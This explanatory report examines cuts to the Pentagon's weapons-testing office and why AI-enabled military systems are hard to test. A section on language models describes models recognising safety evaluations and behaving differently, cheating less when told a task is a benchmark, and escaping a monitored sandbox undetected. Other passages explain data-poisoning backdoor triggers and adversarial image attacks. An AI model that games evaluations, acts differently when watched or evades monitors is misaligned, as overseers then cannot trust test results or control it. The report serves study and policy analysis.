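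After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon took the test office's annual reports off its website, and for years it offered the public only printed copies. Thomas Christie, the office's director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online, and noted that the law already allowed the office to put sensitive material in a classified version. During the Biden administration, officials tried to mark the reports as controlled information, but gave up after public criticism.

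Congress also put the test office's annual report at risk when its defense law for 2017 set the reporting requirement to end in January 2021, as Wifcon's *Revision to distribution of annual report on operational test and evaluation* shows. The requirement has survived, although the report for fiscal year 2025, due by 31 January 2026, is dated March.

### Long vacancies

The test office has often had only an acting director. Everstine reports in *Guertin Confirmed To Lead DOD Test And Evaluation* that the office had no confirmed director from January 2021 until the Senate approved Nickolas Guertin that December. Raymond O'Toole was acting director when the Pentagon approved the F-35 for full-rate production in March 2024. The next confirmed director, Douglas Schmidt, took office that April.

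The office lost most of its staff and a third of its programs while it had no confirmed director. O'Toole was again acting director in spring 2025, and Hegseth's order replaced him with Quade, who had been the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Henninger had her confirmation hearing on 31 July, and the Senate confirmed her in December in a 53–43 vote on dozens of nominees, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard’s new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025). She was sworn in on 23 March 2026.

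A temporary head is easier to remove than a confirmed director, whose removal the president must explain to Congress. Hegseth replaced O'Toole, the temporary head, in the same order that cut the staff. A temporary head can still be independent. O'Toole made one of the office's most contentious recent decisions when he chose to oversee the Golden Dome missile shield.

Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported that Henninger promised at her hearing to press for "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", though not at the expense of live testing. According to POGO, she declined to commit to overseeing particular programs at Congress's request.

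### Was Golden Dome the reason?

Golden Dome is President Donald Trump's plan for a network of ground- and space-based sensors and interceptors to protect the United States from missiles. The administration put its cost at $175 billion. A program counts as "major" if developing it costs more than $525 million or buying it costs more than $3 billion, in 2020 dollars, so the office had good reason to put Golden Dome on its list.

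The test office said in a memo at the end of April 2025 that it would oversee testing of Golden Dome, according to Bertrand's *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, a CNN report based on anonymous officials. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, asked to meet the office. DOGE's representatives seemed surprised that the law required much of the office's work. Musk's company SpaceX was seeking a role in Golden Dome. About a month after the memo, Hegseth cut back the office.

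Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) also relied on several anonymous sources. They said officials had worried that the office would make Golden Dome slower and more expensive, and had taken those concerns to the White House. One source said the office was told that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The sources called Golden Dome the final provocation but not the only cause, and also described long-standing friction with the services and pressure for quick successes.

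The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". In June, when Senator Mark Kelly asked about the connection, Hegseth said the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome" and blamed years of unnecessary delays, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kelly pushes Hegseth on Golden Dome reality, cutting Pentagon testers* (2025). Hegseth's answer means Golden Dome could have been one concern among several, which is close to what the anonymous sources said.

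The reports are credible. The timing is consistent with them, two news organisations described similar events, and the Pentagon later acknowledged in a letter to Warren that DOGE had taken part in its review. The Pentagon was also trying to reduce its workforce at the time, but its target of 5 to 8 percent cannot explain why this office lost more than half its staff. However, no published document links the cut to Golden Dome, some sources may have been staff with a grievance, and the two news organisations could have spoken to the same people. Golden Dome probably contributed to the decision, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason.

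In August 2025 Quade told Warren that the office would work with others to decide "the appropriate level of oversight" for Golden Dome. By then the office had dropped several missile-warning programs from its oversight list that could become part of the shield, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). Since Golden Dome will probably include more than 100 programs, the office could keep Golden Dome itself on the list and still leave many of those programs unexamined.

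### What Congress has done and what has been restored

The public objections came mainly from Democrats. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and said they appeared to be retaliation for decisions the law required. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts in October 2025 and again in August 2026, when they also asked him to put the annual reports back online. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense in 2025 that it did not comment on letters from Congress.

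Congress as a whole, with Republican majorities in both chambers, passed the December 2025 law on the office's budget and outside experts. It also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had still not done so by May 2026.

The office has regained 15 of its lost civilian posts, access to its test data and a confirmed director, but not its senior deputies. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director needs more authority over staffing and leadership posts. The House's defense bill for 2027, which the House passed by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, contains a section on the deputy directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

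The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, Responsible Statecraft reported. If Congress decides that the proposed budget is too small for the office to do its work, as the December 2025 law requires, it can provide more money.

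## Why are AI-enabled systems harder to test?

Even a fully staffed test office would find AI-enabled systems harder to test than most weapons. Testers cannot try a weapon in every condition or retest it after every change, so they generalise. If a howitzer hits its targets at 10 and 20 kilometres, they assume it will do about as well at 15, and that next year's howitzers will perform like the ones they tested. These assumptions are much less reliable for software that learned its behaviour from data.

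The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the problem for the Air Force. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that the service had 75 years of testing experience but no standard way to test AI, and that its projects improvised. In 2025 the Pentagon published guidebooks on AI and on autonomous systems. Both are mainly for developmental testers, but most of the difficulties they describe also affect operational tests.

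### Behaviour learned from examples

The reconnaissance drone's software learned from labelled pictures instead of written rules. A training program adjusted the software's internal numbers, called parameters, until the labels it produced mostly matched those on the pictures. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the training examples are, in effect, the specification for such software.

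Testers learn little from reading the finished software of a machine-learning system. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), these parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation. The guidebook treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", which testers already know how to handle.

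The software may also learn a pattern that nobody intended. Suppose most of the tanks in the drone's training pictures are on dirt tracks and most of the cars are on tarmac. The software might partly learn to tell dirt from tarmac. It would still score well on a separate set of pictures from the same collection, because they share that pattern, but it could mistake a tank on tarmac for a car.

A poor specification can let any weak weapon pass its tests, but it can do more harm in an AI-enabled system because training pushes the software towards whatever the specification measures. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contractor is rewarded for catching as many attacks as possible. Training would then penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms could rise until troops stopped using the detector.

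Requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, incomplete or impossible to test, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). This is less of a problem for operational testers than for developmental testers, because operational testers can still check whether, for example, an infantry company using the system found the enemy.

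### Failures outside the training conditions

A model trained without pictures taken in freezing weather will be inaccurate in freezing weather, as *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, explains. An overall score can hide this weakness.

Suppose the drone's software labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly in the desert but only 60 percent in snow. If the Army holds 90 percent of its test in the desert and the rest in snow, the software scores 91.5 percent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60) and meets its 90 percent requirement. If the Army then sends the drone on a campaign where 70 percent of the vehicles are in snow and the rest are in the desert, the software would label only 70.5 percent of them correctly.

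| | Share of vehicles in desert | Share of vehicles in snow | Labelled correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Campaign | 30% | 70% | 70.5% |

The software is the same in both rows. It meets the requirement only if at least 86 percent of the test takes place in the desert, so whoever chooses the test site largely decides the result. A program office could get a pass simply by using the nearest range.

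Testers can report results for desert and snow separately, but they need enough trials in each. A test with 200 vehicles would include only 20 in snow. If the software labelled 12 of them correctly, its true accuracy in snow could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. With 100 vehicles in snow and 60 correct labels, the range narrows to 50 to 69 percent.

Learned software can fail in conditions that look ordinary, as well as in visibly different ones such as snow. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly with height and speed, and engineers can use physics to predict where exceptions will occur, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense explains that for most machine learning, engineers have no theory for predicting where such exceptions lie. They may be scattered throughout the conditions in which the system normally works well. A tiny change in an image can also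 change the label the system gives it, so testers who see a failure may be unable to reproduce it.

Performance can also decline slowly as dirt builds up on a lens or the landscape changes. The software may give no warning because, according to the National Academies, models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Updates that outdate a test

The contractor can retrain the software on pictures of snow, which would help the soldiers. But the Army would then have an untested model, and repeating the test may take more trials than the Army can afford.

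Suppose the Army wants to show that the drone mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle less than once in 1,000 trials. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 when n is 3,000.

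If the contractor replaces the model every 30 days and testing starts again each time, testers need to run 100 realistic trials a day to finish by the time the next model arrives. At 15 minutes of flying per trial, that is 25 hours of flying every day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials per day for a 30-day model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
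| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

One failure raises the number of trials required from 3,000 to about 4,750. Even a good model may need the longer test, because a model that fails only once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the Army requires, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand pictures of the same ten ambulances on one sunny afternoon give testers much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

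Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety engineers often want. The National Academies cite a common standard of one error in a billion. Showing that a system meets it would take about three billion trials without a failure. The best image-recognition program they cited was right 97.0 percent of the time on a standard set of pictures. They propose designing the whole system to stay safe when the machine-learning component is wrong, for example by adding radar that works when a camera does not.

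### An enemy who chooses the hardest case

Operational tests include the decoys and camouflage that armies have always used, but tricks that would not fool a person can also fool learned software. The National Academies describe an experiment in which small alterations to a stop sign led a recognition program to classify it as a speed limit sign.

This kind of deception makes an average failure rate less informative. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the drone's software label a tank as a car. Testers who try 100 patterns at random have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. An enemy who captures a drone can try patterns for weeks until one works, then paint it on every tank.

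An enemy may also tamper with the training pictures. Suppose it adds pictures of civilian cars with a small yellow triangle on the door, all correctly labelled as civilian. The software may learn that the triangle means "civilian" and work normally until the enemy paints yellow triangles on its tanks. This is a backdoor attack, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies recommend protecting the training data and using software that monitors for bad performance in the field. Testers can plant a backdoor themselves to check whether that software detects it. The National Academies also warn that ordinary hacking is often a bigger danger than these newer attacks, so testers should not neglect it.

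### Operators who trust too much or too little

Accepting a machine's labels without question can be dangerous, as Patriot's crews showed. But operators who trust a good machine too little lose much of its value. Testers want "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its performance in that situation justifies.

Suppose one infantry company learned to use the drone in the desert, where its labels were nearly always right. The soldiers may keep accepting the labels in snow, where 40 percent are wrong. A second company checks every label with binoculars and catches most of the errors, but also spends time checking the 60 percent that are correct.

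Now the contractor improves the software's accuracy in snow to 90 percent. Most of the second company's checks become unnecessary, but the soldiers may take weeks to realise this. If the new version is worse at dusk, they will have to learn that too. An update can therefore make both the test results and the operators' experience out of date.

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and machines work together. Two years later, the Department of Defense still described its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as neither comprehensive nor mature.

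### What testers can do

Designed experiments are the usual way to learn a lot from a few trials. Testers choose the conditions that are likely to matter, vary several of them at once, and use statistics to separate their effects. Six conditions with four settings each, such as four kinds of weather, combine in 4,096 ways, but with a good design testers may be able to estimate the main effects from a few dozen flights. Such a design would almost certainly have exposed the drone's trouble with snow.

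Testers can draw conclusions about combinations of conditions they did not test only by assuming that performance changes smoothly between the ones they did. The Department of Defense warns that, for learned systems, this assumption tends to make testers overestimate predictability and miss the worst failures. It recommends using designed experiments to measure average performance and searching separately for the worst cases.

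In such a search, each result guides the next trial. If the drone's software has trouble recognizing a truck in long shadows, testers try longer shadows, then a different angle, until the software fails. This finds faults much faster than random trials do. But because testers choose the trials to cause failures, they cannot use the number of failures to estimate how often soldiers will encounter them. If testers find no failures, they may simply have searched badly. For some models, mathematical proofs can put a limit on the worst error, but the National Academies say these methods need more research before they can handle larger systems.

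Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, and most automated searches for failures depend on it. But learned software may react to differences between simulated and real images that people cannot see, so testers need to repeat some of the trials live and compare the results. If live and simulated results agree in the desert, that is only weak evidence that they will agree in snow. Testers should be especially careful if the contractor used the same simulator to make its training images, because the software may have learned the simulator's quirks.

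After an update, testers can run the old and new models on the same stored recordings in a few hours and see which labels changed. They can then focus live trials on those cases instead of starting over. The comparison would also reveal whether the new model had improved in snow but become worse in the desert. It provides little evidence about conditions missing from the recordings or how soldiers will respond to the new labels.

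The remaining faults have to be found during use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, states that models in service are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. It recommends continuous monitoring and retraining, with equipment on each platform to record sensor data. Some developers of self-driving cars save data from moments when the driver's and the software's choices differ, and these data are often the most useful.

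The Army would find this harder than a car company does. Commercial tools are often designed for a fast, constant data connection, which a unit at the front may not have. Someone also has to establish the right answer, because if the drone labels a tank as a car and nobody looks again, the recording contains no sign of an error.

Another option is "runtime assurance", in which a monitor checks the learned software while it runs and switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the software seems unreliable. In snow, for example, the drone could stop labelling vehicles and just send the video to a soldier. This can make the drone safer, but it adds to the testing. According to the Department of Defense, testers have to check that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the simpler method is good enough. If the fallback is a person, they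 also have to test for fatigue and slow reactions. The monitor itself has to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which models do poorly.

Several of these methods work best with full access to the model and its training data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include a member of the test office, argue that many methods from AI research do not suit defense programs, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. Testers who are independent of the contractor can therefore have less to examine.

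### Language models that recognise tests

General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, have most of these problems and some of their own. A staff officer might use one model to summarise intelligence reports, write software and draft orders. Testers cannot list all its uses in advance, so they cannot easily choose a representative sample of them. The Department of Defense notes that ChatGPT's ability to write programs surprised even its developers, and describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

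These models can also recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

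A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in use, and the evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. Anthropic examined internal signals from its models during audits and scored whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company said little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

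*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

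*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its score moved substantially in one direction when it was told the right purpose and substantially in the other when it was told a wrong one. A test may therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

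Operational testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test if the conditions are similar enough. This is reasonable for the drone's recognition software, because its label depends on the picture. But a language model also responds to clues that a situation is artificial, such as a scenario that seems too neat. Besides matching the enemy, the weather and the workload, testers therefore need evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not recognise the test.

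In the worst case, this could undo most of the value of a long test. Suppose a language model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 96 percent of them as tests, and its behaviour in those trials gives no information about its behaviour in use. Only the other 120 trials then count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent (3/3,000) to 2.5 percent (3/120). The recognised trials probably carry some information, so the real loss should be smaller. But the model may also have recognised some of the other 120 without writing anything about it.

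One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use a model. Military testers could also place a model in a working headquarters during an exercise, with messages from real staff. But armed forces usually mark exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and those marks would reveal the exercise to the model. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This is probably the best check, but it requires people to use the model first.

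Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may detect that it is being tested even if its written reasoning contains no mention of the test.

Monitoring AI systems in use is becoming less dependable as it becomes more necessary. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions. With the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model's safeguards were turned off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

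Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also miss more than they used to. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

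## Who tests military AI now, and what have the tests found?

As with other weapons, the contractor and program office test military AI first, followed by the service test agency, sometimes under the test office's supervision. Few results are public. Most of what outsiders know about how well these systems work comes from press reports of early trials and from the units that use them, and neither can replace an independent operational test.

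### What the test manual requires

The test office issued the main rules for operational testing of AI, Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. They cover AI-enabled and autonomous systems in every service and on every purchasing route, including secret programs and the middle-tier pathway. A program on the oversight list needs the test office's approval to depart from them.

Many of the rules concern data. The Department of Defense divides the pictures for a system like the reconnaissance drone into four sets. The contractor trains the software on the first set and uses the second to adjust the training. The contractor and the testers share the third, so both can measure the finished model the same way. Only the testers see the fourth, which can't contain any picture from the other three and must include conditions new to the software. If the contractor trained the drone's software on desert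 pictures, the testers might add pictures taken in snow, at dusk and through a scratched lens.

The program manager must also give the testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. This requirement could fill the gap in the test office's legal right to contractors' data. Testers are supposed to help write the contract so that it requires the contractor to hand over the trained model and explain how it was made.

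The service test agency evaluates the soldiers and the software together. It has to find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. Patriot's testers could have learned a lot by measuring these things before 2003. Live-fire testers attack the AI itself. They corrupt its training data, try to deceive it, and query it to extract information an enemy could use.

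After the Army fields the drone, the testers help monitor incoming data for changes that could make the software less accurate. They also support ways to restore an earlier version if an update causes problems.

These rules are demanding but set no general passing standard. Each program chooses its own measures, so a program office that wants an easy test can still ask for a loose requirement. The rules also call for AI experts on the test-planning team, which is harder to arrange now that the test office has lost much of its staff.

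The manual's largest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which the test office intended to add once test methods had matured. Waiting was defensible in 2024, because a detailed rule based on a poor method can produce the hollow testing that GAO described. But the Pentagon has since made generative AI the centre of its plans. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, still describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "emerging".

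There is no sign yet of a revision. A 2026 copy of DAU's log of policy changes lists no later changes to the manual's parent instruction, which was also issued in December 2024.

### What an autonomous weapon needs before fielding

Autonomous weapons must meet a second set of rules, in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its purpose is to make failures less likely and limit the damage when they happen.

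Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive either review for an urgent military need. The 2023 version of the policy is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a decision flowchart and a working group to help programs through the process, but it imposes no major new limits on developing these weapons.

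If the Army wanted to field an armed version of its reconnaissance drone that chose its own targets, the reviewers would first want evidence that the drone works as intended, stays within a set area, can be stopped, and is hard for an enemy to manipulate. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, listed these protections in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego (2026)). The reviewers do not fly the drone themselves, so their decision depends on the quality of the tests.

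Rules for how troops use a weapon can also limit what a test reveals. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can work fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Army could, for example, order soldiers to approve every target for an armed drone that can attack without their approval. If it tests the drone only with soldiers approving targets, it learns little about what will happen when a commander under pressure drops that step. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in much this way in 1991.

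On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Trump also ordered annual reviews from then on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

A yearly review could be useful because AI rules can go out of date quickly, but it could also make testing harder to plan. A program that takes four years to develop a weapon might have to satisfy four versions of the directive, and its managers would have a reason to wait for an easier version.

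### The January 2026 strategy

The order to update the directive followed a broader push for speed. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that slow experiments and fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

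Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He started seven projects to set the pace for adopting AI. They include a competition to find new ways to use AI in combat, a project to build AI agents that help with anything from campaign planning to strikes, and GenAI.mil, which gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration with users.

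The 30-day target leaves little time for an independent test. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and a thorough test takes three, soldiers will be using a newer version before testers finish their report on the old one. Testers would also have to evaluate generative AI without the manual, because its rules exclude the models that Hegseth wants to deploy fastest.

The strategy also changes what program managers gain from speed. Their projects report monthly on how quickly they deploy, and the AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. Measuring impact makes sense, but use is a poor substitute for it. The reconnaissance drone would score well for use even if soldiers flew it every day because their commander required it and spent most of that time checking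 false alerts.

Some of what Hegseth asked for resembles good practice GAO had found in private companies. He wanted operators to try new systems early, developers to collect the operators' comments within days, and failures to lead to quick improvements. This may well expose faults sooner than a single large test at the end. But it is dangerous to let the people rewarded for fast deployment also decide whether the trial went well.

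### Is slowness the greater risk?

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He argued that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve every month, and that an armed force using old ones will fall behind. The case is strongest when the old system is bad, because soldiers who lack a good vehicle-recognition program, for example, are in danger while testers examine the better one.

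The drone example can show when this argument succeeds. Suppose an infantry division will meet 300 enemy tanks over the next three months. Its current software misses 30 percent of them. The new version should miss only 10 percent, but it might have a hidden fault that makes it miss 60 percent. The division can switch immediately, test for two weeks first, or test for the full three months. Assume that testing always finds the fault and that nobody would notice it otherwise.

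| Chance that the new version is faulty | Tanks missed if used at once | Tanks missed after a two-week test | Tanks missed during a three-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| 10% | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 60 | 50 | 90 |

These are averages over both possibilities. With a 20 percent chance of a fault, for example, immediate use leads to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 180, or 60 missed tanks. The three-month test is the worst choice in every row, which supports Hegseth's complaint about slowness. But the short test beats immediate use if the chance of a fault is above 10 percent. To know which row applies, the division needs evidence of how often new versions are faulty, which has to come from tests.

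The example leaves out mistakes that affect people other than the division's own soldiers. If the new software sometimes labels ambulances as tanks, missing fewer tanks does not excuse that mistake. The example also leaves out the possibility that an enemy finds the fault first and exploits it.

In Gallego's version of this last objection, fielding a new weapon too fast can reduce the reach it was meant to give the military. If an autonomous weapon hit friendly troops or local civilians, an allied country could restrict American bases or flights. An adversary who knew this might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, and how it would prevent friendly fire if it shortened testing.

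### What the June memorandum changed

Trump's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is more favourable to testing than the January strategy. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models without delay, but it also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to make sure AI systems are reliable and secure. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the order as a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI.

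Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers a good deal, because a supplier's update can make earlier test results useless, and the testers may not know about it. Having to approve each change gives the government a chance to test it first, though the memorandum does not require such testing.

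The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which were due in early October 2026. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, was to prepare them with the director of national intelligence. A plan for more computing power was to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The NSA's expertise in security makes it a reasonable choice for some of this work. However, a very secure AI program could still send infantry after civilian cars, and the memorandum gives the test office no role.

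The January strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which removes limits that some companies had placed on how their models are used. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine called unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Without suppliers' limits, more depends on how well the government tests the models itself. Those limits are a poor substitute for testing, however, and many people would prefer elected governments to decide how the models are used.

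### Which tests can officials waive?

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. It cannot waive the traditional operational test, which a statute requires, but it can waive most of the rules written specifically for AI, because they are not statutory.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major program before full-rate production | Section 4171 | No, though Congress has exempted some programs |
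| Report on that test to Congress | Sections 139 and 4171 | No |
| Live-fire tests of systems the law covers | Section 4172 | No, the Secretary must waive them and tell Congress |
| Keeping a set of test data from the contractor | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| Giving testers the training data | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| Planning new tests after an update | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
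| Senior review before fielding an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently |

The answers for the last four duties are uncertain because other officials already control exceptions to them. The test office decides whether a program on its oversight list can depart from the manual, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews of autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not explain what should happen if the board and the test office disagree. He also did not say which test rules he wanted the board to remove, so a sensible board might use its power only to remove duplicated paperwork.

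For a major program, the test office's director can probably preserve some of the manual's protections even if the board waives them. For example, the director could reject a test plan that let the drone's contractor train on the test pictures.

This protection covers only part of military AI. Many AI projects consist mainly of software or are too small to be major programs, and the December 2025 law lets some new software programs skip the initial operational test. As a result, the projects most likely to deploy a new model every few weeks often have the weakest legal duty to test it.

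Another difficulty is that the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, also oversees developmental testing. Since August 2025, the same official has supervised the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ("the AI office"), which promotes the use of AI and publishes advice on testing it. That official is thus responsible for speeding up the use of AI, checking it during development and removing rules that slow it down. Many in Congress objected to a similar arrangement before Congress created the test office in 1983.

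Supporters think the new arrangement will get AI to the battlefield faster. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said the change was already helping the office move more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion", because the office had previously reported to the deputy secretary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, said the move would signal to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. That fear now looks misplaced, because the Pentagon has since given AI plenty of priority, but it is unclear whether testing will receive its share.

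The AI office may have changed again since. In October 2026, Soldier Systems (2026) published a statement from a Department of War Super Intelligence Office, which supports the Maven Smart System and wants an "SI-first" military. The office promised that existing programs would continue "under the new banner", so it is probably the AI office with a new name.

### What GAO found in ten projects

In October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to the review, the Pentagon's AI office sets the policy, and the services and defense agencies carry it out. GAO asked ten of these organisations about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents.

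| Question about the project | Answers from the 10 organisations |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | 9 had one or had begun to create one |

*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of the projects had identified their risks and four had not. The four are more worrying, because an office that has listed its risks can test for them. An office that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system also can't be confident that it will notice when the system gets worse.

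A mismatch with the tenets is harder to interpret. The tenets are six broad aims for how the Pentagon should introduce AI. A project could omit them from its documents and still set a good accuracy requirement, or copy them in and never run a useful test. GAO examined management and did not measure whether the ten systems worked.

The ten projects are also a small and unrepresentative sample. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher, so GAO looked at less than 3 percent of them. GAO surveyed the organisations between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, though it updated the project summaries until March 2026. The gaps therefore existed before the latest push for speed, which suggests that the Pentagon started to speed up before its existing safeguards were working properly.

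Some answers described practical obstacles to testing. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force said companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The manual requires program managers to obtain this kind of information for testers. The Air Force's answer suggests the requirement is difficult to enforce when the Pentagon buys a finished commercial model.

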